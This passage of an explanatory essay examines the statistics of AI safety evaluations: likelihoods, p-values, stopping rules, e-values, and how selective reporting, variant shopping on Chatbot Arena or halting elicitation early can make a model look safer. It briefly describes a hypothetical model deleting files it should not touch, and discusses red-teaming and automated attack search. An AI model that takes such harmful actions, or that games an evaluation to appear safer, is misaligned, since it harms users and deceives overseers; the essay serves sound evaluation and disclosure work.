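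The best-known defence is James Berger and Robert Wolpert's book *The Likelihood Principle* (second edition, 1988). They discuss a researcher who keeps collecting data until the p-value falls below 0.05, which can produce a "significant" result even when there is no effect. Mayo and Cox think this is enough to refute the likelihood principle, but Berger and Wolpert blame the p-value.

In September 2026, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota published a version of the theorem that they had checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. It covers experiments with finitely many possible results and parameter values. Under their definition of conditionality, which is broader than the coin-toss version, conditionality alone implies the likelihood principle, and at most four conditioning steps connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. They also prove that a common type of p-value satisfies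 sufficiency but violates conditionality. Whether conditionality should be an equality at all is still disputed, and someone who considers error rates part of the evidence can reject that equality without making a mathematical error.

A developer therefore can't use Birnbaum's theorem to justify withholding information from readers who rely on p-values. Those readers need to know how the developer planned the test and what happened in it. Bayesians with a fixed prior don't need the theorem, because in Bayes' rule the data affect the posterior only through the likelihood. In a 2014 comment on Mayo's article, Evans calls the rule of conditional probability that Bayes' rule follows from far more important than the likelihood principle.

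### What readers can do with a likelihood

A useful likelihood report states the statistical model and gives either the likelihood function or the data needed to calculate it. For the invented test, it could read, "We observed 2 harmful runs in 50. Assuming the runs are independent and have the same harmful-action rate θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸." The developer could add a few likelihood ratios for convenience. For example, the data are 3.5 times as probable at a rate of 4% as at a rate of 10%.

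That ratio is the same whatever the reader's prior. The even-handed reader and the sceptic still end up with different probabilities for 4%, but only because they disagreed before they saw the data.

Readers can also compare rates that the developer never considered. A reader who hopes that the true rate is 1% can put 0.01 into the function and find that the data are about 0.97 times as probable at 1% as at 10%. The 50 runs are therefore almost no help in deciding between the two rates, and a reader could not tell this from a report of "4%, below the 10% limit".

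The developer's actual claim covers every rate below 10%, so how strongly the data favour it depends on how a reader weights the possible rates. Two readers might both treat all rates below 10% as equally probable but disagree about what to expect if the claim is false. The first thinks the rate is then equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and the second anywhere from 10% to 20%. The data favour the claim by about 78 to 1 for the first reader but only about 9 to 1 for the second. The first ratio is higher because the first reader gives weight to rates such as 50%, which would make 2 harmful runs in 50 nearly impossible. If the developer published only one of these ratios, it would impose one reader's assumptions on everyone, whereas each reader can do their own calculation with the likelihood function.

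Likelihoods also make it easy to combine independent studies. Suppose a second tester runs the same model under the same conditions and finds 3 harmful runs in 50. This result favours 4% over 10% by 1.3 to 1. Multiplying the unrounded ratios from the two studies gives 4.7 to 1, the same ratio as pooling the data into 5 harmful runs in 100. P-values don't combine this way. For a hypothesised rate of 10%, the two p-values are 0.11 and 0.25. Their product, 0.028, looks significant, but the p-value for the pooled data is 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

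Multiplying the likelihoods requires the unknown rate to be the same in both studies, and comparing them can help show when it isn't. Suppose the second tester had found 15 harmful runs in 50. The best single rate for both studies is then 17%, but separate rates of 4% and 30% make the combined data about 770 times as probable. The two testers may have used different versions of the model, different tasks or different scoring rules.

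A ratio of 3.5 may not mean the same in every kind of study. The philosopher Ian Hacking raised this doubt in a review of *Likelihood* (1972), in which the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards proposed that scientists use likelihood ratios without priors. Hacking imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, when the numbers start at 1. The best-supported estimate of how many tanks the enemy has made is 2,176. The data favour this number over 3,000 by a ratio of about 1.4, and measuring an object with a slightly inaccurate instrument could give the same ratio between two possible widths. Hacking saw no reason to call the support equal in the two cases. For a Bayesian, the ratio means the same in both because it multiplies the prior odds by the same factor. Readers without priors can't interpret it this way, so they should be cautious about setting a single threshold, such as 10 to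 1, for all studies.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his work on AI risk, has argued that scientific papers should report likelihoods instead of p-values. He makes the case in a dialogue between a Bayesian, a working scientist and a confused undergraduate, which starts with a coin that lands heads five times and then tails. This sequence is 4.3 times as probable with a coin that lands heads five sixths of the time as with a fair coin. A reader who later wants to consider a coin that lands heads nine tenths of the time can calculate from the same six tosses that the ratio for that coin is about 3.8.

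The Bayesian wants papers to contain the raw data and "helpfully calculate some likelihood functions on it", so publishing a likelihood in place of the data would not satisfy the proposal. One claimed advantage of likelihoods is that they would encourage researchers to share data, because the calculation uses the exact observations. With p-values, researchers instead treat an observation as one member of a class of equally extreme results.

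The Bayesian argues that papers should never report posteriors, because a posterior should take account of all the relevant evidence. An experimenter may not know about someone else's study, and a new one might appear a week later. The experimenter should contribute one data set and its likelihood, and leave it to others to choose priors and combine the studies. In AI evaluations, a developer would publish its 50 runs and the likelihood calculation, but not "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 10%".

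Under the proposal, no result counts as a failure either, since every data set favours some hypotheses over others. This may make researchers less likely to leave disappointing results unpublished, although the Bayesian admits that some still will. Reporting likelihoods also makes a shrinking effect harder to overlook. Two studies may both find a "significant" effect, but if one finds 0.4 and the other 0.1, they support different hypotheses.

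The scientist in the dialogue replies that different problems need different tools, and that a new system will have undiscovered faults. The Bayesian concedes that science has hardly tried the approach. The scientist also worries about invented priors, and the Bayesian answers that choosing a p-value threshold is just as subjective. That is a fair reply, but it does not make choosing a prior any easier.

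The claim that likelihoods have no equivalent of "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one is significant, is more doubtful. The dialogue notes that any sequence of 20 coin tosses favours the hypothesis "this coin was rigged to produce exactly this sequence" over a fair coin by about a million to one. A Bayesian deals with this by giving such a contrived hypothesis a very low prior probability. But a paper that prints only selected ratios can still give a false impression. From the same 50 runs, a developer could truthfully announce that the data favour 4% over 20% by 250 to 1, and not mention that they favour 4% over 10% by only 3.5 to 1. Publishing the data or the full likelihood function, rather than only a ratio, lets readers check the comparison that matters to them.

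### From evidence to disclosure

The likelihood principle is about evidence, not about what outsiders need to check a report. Even a reader who fully accepts it must assume that the statistical model is right, that the developer reported the data without selection, and that the scores are correct before agreeing that the developer need disclose only the likelihood.

Birnbaum's argument assumes that the model is true, and Rougier adopts the same assumption as a "working hypothesis" before stating any principle. But outsiders often want to question the model. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, needed a new likelihood function for their flexible curve and could not have obtained it from the one for METR's model. Similarly, the likelihood θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸ doesn't show whether both harmful actions occurred on the same task, which a reader would need to know to check that the runs were independent. The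 likelihood principle doesn't forbid such checks. In his comment on Mayo, Evans complains that people have misunderstood Birnbaum's theorem as a reason not to make them.

Selective reporting changes the evidence even if every published number is true. Suppose the developer carried out two sets of 50 runs and reported only the set with fewer harmful actions. The reader then needs the probability that the better of two sets would contain 2 harmful runs, which is only 1.8 times as high at a rate of 4% as at 10%. About half of the apparent 3.5 to 1 ratio therefore came from selective reporting. The Bayesian in Yudkowsky's dialogue allows for this problem by saying that likelihoods cannot deceive anyone unless the researcher lies about data or omits some.

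Scoring errors can do more damage. If the scorer detects only half of the harmful actions and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 4% would look like 2%, and a true rate of 10% would look like 5%. The correct likelihood is then proportional to (θ/2)²(1 − θ/2)⁴⁸, and the same reported counts favour 10% over 4% by 1.4 to 1, instead of favouring 4%.

The likelihood principle holds in all of these cases. Each has a correct likelihood function, but readers need more than the developer's published θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸ to calculate it. The raw data that Yudkowsky asks for would help most with the choice of statistical model, because readers could fit a different one. But a table of 50 scores would not reveal a second set of runs that the developer left out or a harmful action that the scorer missed.

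## Whether the stopping rule must be disclosed

A table of 50 scores also doesn't show why the testers stopped at 50. They may have chosen that number beforehand, run out of money, or liked the results so far. Readers who calculate p-values need to know the reason because it affects the p-values, while those who use likelihoods can often but not always ignore it. Statisticians have argued since the 1950s about which group is mistaken.

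### The same runs under two stopping rules

Suppose the developer decided in advance to do 50 runs, and the second harmful action came on the last of them. The p-value for a rate of 10% is then the 0.11 given earlier, the total probability of 0, 1 or 2 harmful runs:

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.112

Now suppose the developer had instead decided to keep testing until the second harmful action, whenever it came. A result is then at least as favourable as the actual one if the test lasts 50 runs or longer, which happens when the first 49 runs contain at most one harmful action:

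0.9⁴⁹ + 49 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.037

With the same 50 transcripts, the developer has now ruled out a rate of 10% at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-values differ by 0.075, which is the probability that exactly two of the 50 runs are harmful and both come before run 50. In a test of fixed size, such a sequence counts towards the p-value because it also gives 2 in 50. It doesn't count when the developer waits for the second harmful action, because the developer would have stopped earlier and reported a worse result.

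If the developer fixed the number of runs at 50, the likelihood of 2 harmful runs is 1225 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸, where θ is the probability that a run is harmful. If the developer planned to stop at the second harmful run, the likelihood is 49 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸, because the last run must be harmful and the other harmful run can be any of the first 49. The first expression is 25 times the second at every value of θ, so under either rule the likelihood at θ = 4% is 3.5 times the likelihood at θ = 10%.

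### The stopping rule principle

Under the stopping rule principle, the same data provide the same evidence whatever rule ended the experiment. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, restricts it to "noninformative" rules, which provide no information about the hypothesis beyond what the data provide. The principle follows from the likelihood principle. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage presented it to psychologists in 1963, writing, "It is not even necessary that you stop according to a plan." They said researchers could stop when they were tired, the telephone rang or the money ran out.

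The mathematics is short. The probability of getting a particular sequence of results and stopping there is a product,

g(data; θ) × s(data)

where g is the probability of the results themselves, and s is the probability that the testers carry on after each earlier run and stop after the last. If s does not depend on θ, it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and makes no difference to any comparison between rates. Under both of the developer's rules, s is 1 for the observed sequence, because either rule would have ended the test at run 50 and not before.

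Another argument for the principle is that the design of such an experiment is in the end what the experimenter intended to do, which is "locked up inside his head", where nobody judging the experiment can see it. At a 1959 meeting, recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Savage recalled hearing this argument from the statistician George Barnard in 1952. Savage said he had never been comfortable with it, though later writers often credit him with it. Barnard had since narrowed his view. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when choosing among clearly stated hypotheses, but relevant when checking data against a single hypothesis with no stated alternative.

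Sprenger (2009), in *Evidence and Experimental Design in Sequential Trials*, describes a dishonest experimenter who plans 46 trials, gets 29 successes, and finds a p-value of 0.052 for the hypothesis that success and failure are equally likely. She then claims that she had planned to stop at the 17th failure, and the p-value falls to 0.036. She has faked no data, so no one who repeats the study can catch her. The developer with a p-value of 0.112 could get 0.037 by telling the same lie. Sprenger adds that even honest researchers can't list in advance every event that might end a study.

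Outsiders have good reason to distrust a stopping rule that a developer first mentions after the test. They have less reason to do without a stopping rule, because the developer can give an outsider a test plan that states the rule before the first run, and can log when each run takes place.

### Testing until the result is good enough

At the same meeting, the medical statistician Peter Armitage agreed that likelihoods do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. He warned that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

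Suppose the developer is disappointed by a p-value of 0.112, so it adds runs and recalculates the p-value after each one as if the total number of runs had been fixed in advance. Eleven more harmless runs would make the result 2 harmful runs in 61, with a p-value of 0.049. If the true rate of harmful runs is 10%, the next eleven runs will all be harmless 31% of the time.

Suppose a developer checks the results after every run and declares success once the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful runs falls below 10%. The developer can first do so after 29 harmless runs in a row, and then at 1 harmful run in 46, 2 in 61, 3 in 76 and 4 in 89. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of ever declaring success is 11% for a developer who gives up after 100 runs, not the nominal 5%, and success is certain if there is no limit on the number of runs. Edwards, Lindman and Savage knew that significance tests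 have this property and considered it a fault.

For a normally distributed measurement, looking at the data five times and testing at the 5% level each time raises the false-positive rate to about 14%. Ten looks raise it to nearly 20%, according to a 1974 article by Klim McPherson that the James Lind Library describes in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten looks would restore the overall rate to 5%. He also wanted trial protocols to specify the number and timing of the looks in advance. Smaller departures from a plan also raise the false-positive rate. Fletcher cites simulations of psychologists who collect 20 observations per group and add 10 more if the result is not significant. Adding the extra observations in this way was enough to raise the rate by about half.

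Deborah Mayo, whose criticism of Birnbaum's argument came up earlier, counts such error rates as part of the evidence. She argues that a likelihood ratio measures only how well two hypotheses fit the data, and that a reader must also ask how easily the procedure could have produced a good fit by mistake. Critics reply that this would mean penalising honest researchers for what they might have done. Mayo rejects this in a blog post, *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (QRPs are "questionable research practices"). If a researcher planned 100 observations, made them and got a p-value of 0.02, the p-value remains 0.02 even if a worse result would have tempted the researcher to continue.

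A commenter under the post objected that every p-value depends on what the researchers would have done with different data. The developer's two p-values support this objection. Both come from the same 50 runs, and they differ only because the developer would have stopped earlier under one of the rules. Mayo can still exclude vague temptations from the procedure, but she has to include the plan, and outsiders can check a plan only if someone wrote it down. In an earlier post, *George Barnard's birthday* (2017), she points to preregistered reports, in which researchers file their plans in advance, as a case where the plan isn't just in someone's head.

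### How often likelihoods can mislead

Armitage asked Savage whether a determined experimenter could mislead a Bayesian in the same way. Savage answered with an urn that contains either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn multiplies the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" by 3, and each black ball divides it by 3. To get a ratio above 10, the experimenter must at some point have drawn three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of this happening is 1 in 27, even with unlimited draws.

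If a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of a given rival has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k. In the model test, each harmless run multiplies the ratio for a 4% harm rate over a 10% harm rate by 0.96/0.90, or about 1.07, and each harmful run multiplies it by 0.4. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.067 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1, so extra runs do not raise the ratio on average. A developer who tests until the data favour 4% by 20 to 1 will then succeed at most 5% of the time, even with unlimited runs.

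The protection is weaker when the reader considers a whole range of rates. If a reader starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable, their probability that the rate is 10% or more always equals the fixed-size p-value the developer would get with one extra harmless run. A developer can therefore exploit this reader almost as easily as it can exploit the significance test. If the true rate is exactly 10% and the developer tests until this reader is 95% sure that it is lower, the developer has a 12% chance of succeeding within 100 runs and is certain to succeed eventually if it never stops trying.

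Savage similarly conceded that if a quantity is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince a Bayesian with a broad prior that it is positive. He replied that this Bayesian had started out very confident that the quantity was not so close to zero. Likewise, the flat-prior reader gave a probability of only 0.1% to rates between 10% and 10.1%. To move this reader from 10% to 95% confidence in the claim, the data must favour it by 171 to 1. If the claim is false, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 171, averaged over the rates of 10% or more that the reader thought possible.

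The reader is thus safe on average, by their own prior, but not at every rate. David Cox complained at the meeting that such a prior partly prejudges the question by making small departures improbable. In *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, I. J. Good advised imagining the possible results of an enormous experiment beforehand and choosing a prior that would still seem sensible after any of them. A prior that suits a thousand trials might not meet that standard. For a safety limit, the error matters little in practice, because a reader who believes that a rate of 10.1% is below 10% is not far wrong.

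Some priors give no such protection. Bayesians sometimes use a uniform prior over the whole number line, whose total probability is infinite rather than 1. Mayo points out that with this prior an experimenter can make certain, by choosing when to stop, that the reader's 95% interval excludes the true value. Sprenger cites a 1996 result by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld that an experimenter cannot force a chosen conclusion on a Bayesian in this way, but Fletcher adds that the result requires the prior to obey the usual rules of probability, including for infinite collections of possibilities. The flat prior on a harmful-action rate obeys them, since a rate can only be between 0 and 100%.

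Fletcher does not think this settles the matter, because an experiment can be too unreliable without being certain to mislead. In his example, half the flies in a population have white eyes, and the rival hypothesis is that 60% do. A researcher catches flies until the data favour 60% or until they have caught seven. They end up favouring the false hypothesis 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they always catch seven. Yet under the stopping rule principle, identical catches from the two designs count as identical evidence.

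The example depends on a very weak standard of evidence. When the researcher stops in favour of 60%, the likelihood ratio is never more than 1.2 to 1, and few readers would act on that. Someone who requires a ratio of 20 to 1 has the 5% guarantee under any such stopping rule. But Fletcher is right that a follower of the principle has to treat the two designs alike after the fact, and he aims to show a drawback of the principle, not to refute it.

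Many Bayesians would accept that consequence and still care about the stopping rule when planning a test. Backe (1999), in *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments*, argues that the rule helps in judging how well a planned experiment will separate hypotheses, and that both schools should reject some rules on this ground. Sprenger agrees that the rule matters before the experiment and not afterwards. This is sound advice for people planning a test, but, as Fletcher notes, it doesn't help someone interpreting a finished test whose designers ignored it.

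### E-values

A newer family of methods keeps the guarantee about error rates without requiring a fixed stopping rule. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) bases these methods on the e-value, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It describes the e-value as the payout on a $1 bet, where the amount depends on the data. If the hypothesis is true, bettors can't expect to make money, so a payout of $20 is evidence against it. The chance of a payout at least that large under a true hypothesis is at most 1 in 20, so rejecting the hypothesis when that happens gives a test at the 5% level.

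Gamblers who spend their winnings on another ticket still can't expect a profit if the hypothesis is true. Testers can likewise multiply the e-values from successive batches of data, even if they decided to collect the next batch because of the last result. With some e-values, testers can also stop at any point within a batch. Statisticians call these methods "anytime-valid".

The likelihood ratio for 4% over 10% is an e-value of this kind, since it does not grow on average if the true rate is 10% or higher. A developer who starts with $1 has $3.54 after 2 harmful actions in 50 runs, well short of $20. Reaching $20 would take another 27 harmless runs, for a total of 2 harmful actions in 77 runs. The developer who wrongly treated each total as fixed needed only 2 in 61, so the guarantee requires 16 extra runs here. With it, a developer may check the results after every run and stop at any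 time.

But the developer must choose the bet in advance. Had the developer bet on a rate of 1% instead of 4%, the same 50 runs would have turned $1 into $0.97. If the developer picks 4% after seeing 2 in 50, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Grünwald and colleagues show that a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio averaged over a prior, is always an e-value when the hypothesis being tested is a single value. When the hypothesis is a range, only certain pairs of priors produce an e-value. An outsider therefore needs evidence that the developer fixed the hypothesis, the scoring and the betting rule before seeing the runs they apply to. The developer may change the bet between runs in response to earlier results, but must count every run.

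### Red-teaming and elicitation

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and they rarely use a statistical plan to set the number of attempts. Suppose a team does 20 sessions a week and stops after the first week without a new kind of failure. If each session has a 10% chance of producing one, any given week has a 12% chance of passing without one, but the chance of at least one such week in ten is 73%.

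Under this rule the final week is always quiet, whether the model is safe or dangerous, so the evidence lies in how many weeks it took, and a report that covers only the final week provides none. Barnard similarly remarked that when a researcher vows to test for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at the 1 in 10,000 level, one should look at how long it took him. With a log of every week, a reader who uses likelihoods can account for the earlier failures and ignore the rule.

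Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to stop such testing with a guarantee. They want to limit the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. For each candidate probability u, their procedure multiplies a stake after every session by

1 + λ(u − N)

where N is 1 if the session produced a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true probability is u or higher, the stake does not grow on average, so a large stake is evidence that the probability is lower. With u at 10% and λ at 1, 32 sessions in a row without a new failure multiply the stake by more than 20.

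The true probability falls as testers discover more kinds of failure, so the procedure also starts a new bet at every session and takes a weighted average. It then gives an upper bound that developers can check as often as they like, stopping when it drops below their limit. On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues got tighter bounds this way than from a classic estimator corrected for repeated looks.

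To check such a bound, an outsider needs the definition of a failure, the rule for calling a failure new, the limit and the permitted error rate. The basic version also requires the sessions to be random draws from the expected use of the model. Li and colleagues extend the method to other ways of choosing tasks, but the testers must know how these differ from expected use, and a red team that follows its hunches usually does not.

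Automated red-teaming has the same difficulty. *CART* (2026) describes a system that works within a fixed testing budget and uses earlier results to decide where to search next. It found a higher failure rate than static tests on every model with an available comparison. That rate depends on the search method and budget as well as the model, so readers can't convert it into a rate for ordinary use from the budget alone. The system saves complete trajectories, so others can examine how the search went.

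Elicitation, the attempt to find out what a model can do, often ends when progress stalls. Suppose a team stops after three new prompting ideas in a row fail to raise the score. If each idea has a 20% chance of raising it, the team's next three attempts will all fail 51% of the time. The best score so far may therefore be well below what the model can do, and a developer who would prefer a low score for a dangerous ability has little reason to try a fourth idea. A reader needs to know how many ideas the team tried, the score after each, and what counted as a stall.

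### Stopping for reasons outside the record

The rules that leave the likelihood unchanged all depend only on the recorded results or on events unrelated to the harmful-action rate. Suppose that after run 50 a colleague tried the model once on a similar task, the model deleted files it should not have touched, and the team ended the test. The report would still give 2 harmful runs in 50. But the reason for stopping amounts to a third harmful run, so the correct likelihood is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁴⁸. The likelihood ratio for a rate of 4% over 10% is then 1.4, not 3.5. In the formula for the stopping rule principle, s now depends on θ, so the reader can't treat it as a constant.

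The choice of stopping rule can also be informative. James Berger and Robert Wolpert, in their book defending the likelihood principle, suggest that a Bayesian might change their prior on learning that an experimenter chose to sample until significance, since the choice may reflect what the experimenter knows. Fletcher accepts this but points out that the rule is then informative, so the stopping rule principle does not apply to it. It is also unclear which way the reader should adjust. A developer who plans to test until the p-value is low enough may suspect that the rate is close to 10%, or may be confident that it is far below 10% and want to convince others.

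### What each school needs

A reader who uses p-values needs to know the stopping rule. For a planned test, the reader needs the intended number of runs, when the testers looked at the results, what result would have made them stop at each look, and any departure from the plan. A dated copy held by someone outside the team makes the plan credible.

A reader who uses likelihoods or priors doesn't need to know how many times the testers checked the results, but does need the results of every run up to the end and the reason for stopping. Even a reader who fully accepts the stopping rule principle has to know the reason before deciding that it is irrelevant. "We ran out of budget" is usually enough, but if the reason is "we stopped after an internal review", the reader also needs to know what the review found. For an e-value, the developer doesn't have to disclose when the testers checked the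 results, but does have to disclose the betting rule and show when it was fixed.

If the developer publishes all the runs but no stopping rule, an outsider can still do one test, provided the testers did not act on information outside the record. The outsider spreads $1 evenly over bets on every rate from 0 to 10%, without using the data to choose the bets. With 2 harmful runs in 50, the dollar grows to about $2.25. Rejecting a rate of 10% at the 5% level would require $20, so without a stopping rule the outsider has no grounds for rejecting it.

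## Tests, model versions and analyses that were not reported

The outsider's $1 test works only if the developer has published every run. The developer may have run other tests, tried other versions of the model or analysed the data in other ways, and left these out. The reporting rule is the rule, stated or not, by which the developer chose what to report. It is separate from the stopping rule, which determines what data exist.

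If a developer keeps adding runs until the result looks good, readers can still calculate the right likelihood as long as the developer publishes every run. They can't if the developer discards each disappointing set of 50 runs, starts again and publishes only the last set, because the published data then omit the harmful actions in the discarded sets.

Developers can also choose among analyses of the same data. Suppose a tool crashed during one of the two harmful runs, and the developer excludes that run. That leaves 1 harmful run in 49 and lowers the p-value for a rate of 10% from 0.112 to 0.037. The exclusion may be reasonable, but a reader needs to know whether the developer decided on it before seeing the scores and whether harmless runs with crashes were also excluded. The dispute over how many comparisons to correct for in OpenAI's biology study was also about a choice of analysis.

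### Alice and Bob

The statistician Thomas Lumley's blog post *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* explains why such choices matter even to people who never use p-values. In his example, Alice collects data on several unknown quantities, each either zero or some meaningful value δ. Bob is interested in the same quantities but can't afford to collect data, so he reads Alice's papers. She always publishes the likelihood ratio for the first quantity, which interests everyone most, but what she publishes about the others varies.

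Alice has all the measurements, and her likelihood ratio for each quantity depends only on the measurements of that quantity, so her conclusions don't depend on what she publishes. Bob has only her papers, so he has to consider how probable each paper was under each hypothesis.

Suppose Alice reports only whether she found strong evidence that the second quantity is δ. Let α be the probability that she finds strong evidence when the true value is zero, and β the probability that she fails to find it when the true value is δ. If she reports strong evidence, Bob's likelihood ratio for δ over zero is

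(1 − β) / α

If α is 5% and β is 20%, Alice's report favours δ by 16 to 1. If α is 20% and β is unchanged, the same report favours δ by only 4 to 1. Bob needs to know α and β, which users of p-values call the type I and type II error rates, even though neither he nor Alice has calculated a p-value.

In another version, Alice studies many quantities, publishes the likelihood ratio when the evidence is strong, and otherwise writes that there wasn't enough evidence. If Bob uses only the published ratios, he will end up believing that every quantity is δ, whatever their true values. In the last version, she publishes all the ratios if the evidence is strong for any of the less interesting quantities, and only the first ratio if not. Bob's likelihood then also depends on how many quantities she studied and on the values of the other quantities.

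An AI tester could mislead readers in the same way without intending to. Suppose Alice tests a model with 50 runs every month, publishes the number of harmful runs if it is 2 or fewer, and otherwise reports the month as inconclusive. If the true rate of harmful runs is 10%, she will publish a count in about one month out of nine. Each published count is at least 3.5 times as likely under a 4% rate as under a 10% rate, so after five of them a reader might think the evidence favours 4% by more than 500 to 1. But the reader would also have seen about 40 inconclusive months, each of which is 2.7 times as likely under a 10% rate as under a 4% rate.

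Bob can apply the likelihood principle only to the data Alice chose to publish, so it doesn't correct for what she left out. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994, in a passage quoted by Senn (2008), that a Bayesian posterior is the same whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or after looking at the data. That is true for Alice because her posterior already takes account of everything she measured, but it is true for Bob only if she gives him all of those data.

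Lumley says Alice leaves out bad results because they "just aren't that interesting" to her, not because she is hiding them. The problem disappears if she publishes an estimate for every quantity.

### The lowest count of ten

Now suppose the developer tried ten prompt set-ups, which are different versions of the instructions that the model receives with each task. It did 50 runs with each and reported only the lowest count, 2 harmful runs in 50. If the true rate is 10% for every set-up, each has an 11.2% chance of producing 2 or fewer harmful runs. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

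1 − (1 − 0.112)¹⁰ = 0.69

The p-value is therefore 0.69 rather than 0.11. Even if the best set-up had produced no harmful runs, the p-value would be 0.0504, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the developer's pass mark is four harmful runs, at least one of the ten set-ups will pass 99.6% of the time.

Readers who use likelihoods need a new formula as well. Let X be the number of harmful runs with one set-up, and k the number of set-ups. The lowest count is exactly 2 if every count is at least 2 but not every count is at least 3, so the likelihood is

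P(X ≥ 2; θ)ᵏ − P(X ≥ 3; θ)ᵏ

where θ is the harmful-action rate. With k = 1, this is the ordinary probability of 2 harmful runs in 50. For other values of k, the function has a different shape, so a reader can't drop k as a constant.

| Set-ups tried | Probability that the lowest count is 2, at a rate of 4% | The same, at a rate of 10% | How strongly the report favours 4% over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
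| 1 | 27.6% | 7.8% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 14.5% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 20.1% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 28.9% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 40.3% | 0.015 |

If "2 in 50" is the lowest count from ten set-ups, it is 67 times as likely when the rate is 10% as when it is 4%. At a rate of 4%, the lowest of the ten counts would almost certainly have been 0 or 1.

The reader also needs to know how the developer chose the result. Suppose it tried one set-up after another until it counted 2 or fewer harmful runs, and reported only that last count, which was 2. If the reader doesn't know how many set-ups came before, the likelihood is the probability of exactly 2 harmful runs divided by the probability of 2 or fewer. This likelihood is 1.7 times as high for a harmful-run rate of 10% as for a rate of 4%.

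These calculations assume that all the set-ups have the same rate. Ten prompts given to the same model for the same tasks are unlikely to have unrelated rates, so most readers should want to know how many prompts were tried. If the rates were unrelated, the nine unreported counts would be irrelevant to the reported set-up, and its 2 in 50 would still favour 4% by 3.5 to 1.

The set-up with the lowest count may really be the safest, and the developer may plan to release the model with it. Doing 50 fresh runs with that set-up alone is a good check. If its true rate of harmful runs is 10%, the chance of getting 2 or fewer is back to 11%.

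Publishing all ten counts also works, because readers then don't need to know which one the developer would have picked. Suppose the counts were 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9, for a total of 50 harmful runs in 500. If the rate is the same throughout, these counts are about 19 million times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 4%.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A well-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which AI model i has strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

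*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. A random sample of contests collected from the site in early 2025 showed that companies were testing unreleased models under aliases. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 models over the period. The companies could withdraw variants without publishing their scores.

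If a company tests N variants and publishes only the highest estimated score, its expected score is higher than if it had tested one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

Here β̂ₖ is the estimated score of variant k, and N is at least 2. Every estimate contains some random error, so a company that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

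They also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, as the paper discloses.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit several variants. It objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. By its own analysis, choosing among 50 variants raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence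 intervals, so the difference in their scores was noise.

The difference between the identical copies was probably noise, but a company exploits noise when it publishes only its best score. The intervals for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. With intervals that wide, the best of ten identical models would score about 16 points above its true level on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. This is much less than 100 points, and LMArena is right that new votes remove the advantage, because they arrive after the company has made its choice. But a safety test on a fixed set of prompts usually gets no new data of this kind. Readers also can't learn from a public policy on private testing how many variants came before a particular score.

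Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a provider may test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal in full. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. If a company later releases a variant, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. If a model is already available to the public, nobody can stop a test of it once the test begins, and Arena publishes the score.

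### Selective reporting in safety evaluations

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, mentions that the problem of testing many variants might spread to safety reports. It also describes how a developer may report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

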